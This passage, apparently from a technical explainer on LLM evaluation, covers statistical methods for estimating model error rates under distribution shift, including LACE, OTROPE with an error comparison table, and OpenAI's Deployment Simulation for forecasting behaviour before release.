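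Let Z be a recorded property of a prompt, such as its difficulty, and let w(Z) be how many times more common that value is among users' prompts than in the benchmark. Let S be the cheap signals, such as a judge's score and the model's stated confidence. The deployment-weighted estimate is

r̂ = ℓ̄_graded − β · (S̄_graded − S̄_all).

Each bar denotes an average over benchmark prompts with weights w(Z), either over the prompts that people graded or over all of them. Apart from these weights, the formula is the same as in tuned prediction-powered inference, with β in place of λ, so a biased judge again does not bias the estimate. LACE chooses β by regressing the weighted losses on the weighted signals.

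With n human grades on a random fraction π of the benchmark, the variance is approximately

(1/n) · Var(w(Z)(ℓ − r)) · (1 − (1 − π)R²),

where R² is the share of the variance of the weighted losses that the signals explain. In the example with easy and hard prompts, 100 human grades on a benchmark of 1,000 prompts give a standard error of 6.9 points. Signals with an R² of 0.5 reduce it to 5.1.

Zhang and colleagues describe the deployment-weighted score as a theoretical extension and did not test it. In their experiments, they estimated how accuracy varies with Z within a benchmark. They took 500 prompts from each of eight benchmarks, hid all but 50, 100 or 200 of the grades, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge three smaller models. The mean squared error was 5.5 times smaller on average than with the human grades alone, and between 2.7 and 11 times smaller in individual cases.

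These savings would be smaller for a wider population of prompts, because the experiments measured error relative to the model's accuracy on the same 500 prompts. Grading all 500 would give only 2.5 times as many grades as grading 200, so 2.5 is the largest possible gain with 200 grades for a wider population. By the paper's formulas for grouped prompts, the measured gains correspond to a factor of nearly four with 50 grades and about two with 200 for the wider population.

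The theory also assumes that w(Z) is known and that covariate shift holds with Z as the only input, for both the signals and the grades. If Z is only the difficulty level, every other difference between benchmark and user prompts is an omitted variable.

### When the answers change

A developer who replaces a model may have human grades for the old model's answers but none for the new one's. The prompts can have the same distribution while the answers differ. The old grades are still useful if a grade depends on the prompt and the answer but not on which model wrote the answer.

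The textbook weight for an old answer is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. This weight fails for long texts because a text's probability is a product over its tokens, the word fragments a model produces one at a time. If the new model gives each token a probability 5% lower, the ratio for a 500-token answer is 0.95⁵⁰⁰, less than one in a hundred billion. These probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models.

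*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) embeds each prompt and answer together. It weights the old answers to minimize the optimal-transport distance between their embeddings and those of the new answers. In the method's basic form, each old answer's weight is the share of new answers for which it is the nearest old answer. The estimate is the judge's average score for the new answers plus the weighted average of the judge's errors on the old ones. It is consistent if the judge's errors vary smoothly with the embedding and the old answers cover the range of the new ones.

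Such matching needs a lot of data. If the embeddings effectively vary in ten dimensions, the theory guarantees only that 1,024 times as many old grades will halve the matching error.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on two collections of human preferences, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. They designated some models as old and others as new, hid the human preferences for the new models, and estimated how often people preferred the new models' answers to those of a set of opponents. The judge was a majority vote of small language models. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

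| Data and new model | OTROPE | Prediction-powered inference | Doubly robust, classifier weights | DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge, no human grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | 6.6 | 9.7 | 12.3 | 16.4 |
| RewardBench 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.8 | 12.2 | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 | 2.9 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.3 | 10.8 | 9.3 | 22.8 |

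The last column shows how risky it is to rely on a model's grades alone. On RewardBench 2, OTROPE's error varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points.

For comparison, if people grade the new model's answers directly and prefer it about half the time, the average of n grades is off by about 40/√n points. About 37 grades would match the 6.6-point error in the first row, where OTROPE used 1,600 old grades. Matching its GPT-4 result would take about 190 grades.

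### Results from real users

These studies differ in where their prompts, shifts and grades come from:

| Study | Prompts | Shift | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seegmiller and Preum | real users | real: months, users, places | GPT-4o |
| Wang and colleagues | benchmarks | real: API and website | mostly answer keys |
| Shi and colleagues | benchmarks | from one benchmark to another | mostly similarity to reference code |
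| Lin and colleagues | benchmark problems, other texts | mostly artificial | answer keys, human and simulated labels |
| Zhang and colleagues (LACE) | benchmarks | none | answer keys |
| Xiang and colleagues | human preference data | researchers' choice of old and new models | human preferences |

None of them uses benchmark grades to predict a model's error rate among real users and then checks the prediction against human grades of the responses those users received.

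OpenAI has checked forecasts against real use, although the forecasts didn't come from benchmarks. Its *Deployment Simulation* takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer from each and has the candidate model write a new one. The frequency of undesired behaviour in the new answers is the forecast for the released model. Because the inputs are real users' conversations, including the history, the method needs no reweighting as long as users keep asking for similar things. After release, OpenAI can check the forecast by measuring the same behaviour in real traffic.

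*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4, the forecast got the direction of change right 92% of the time among kinds of behaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. Getting the direction right is easier than estimating a rate. Regenerating a single answer also doesn't show how the user would have responded, so the forecast could miss a problem that builds up over several messages.

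Outside researchers usually cannot see private conversations, so OpenAI has also studied whether public WildChat conversations can stand in for them. WildChat's users chose to share their data in return for free access, so their prompts may differ from those of other users.
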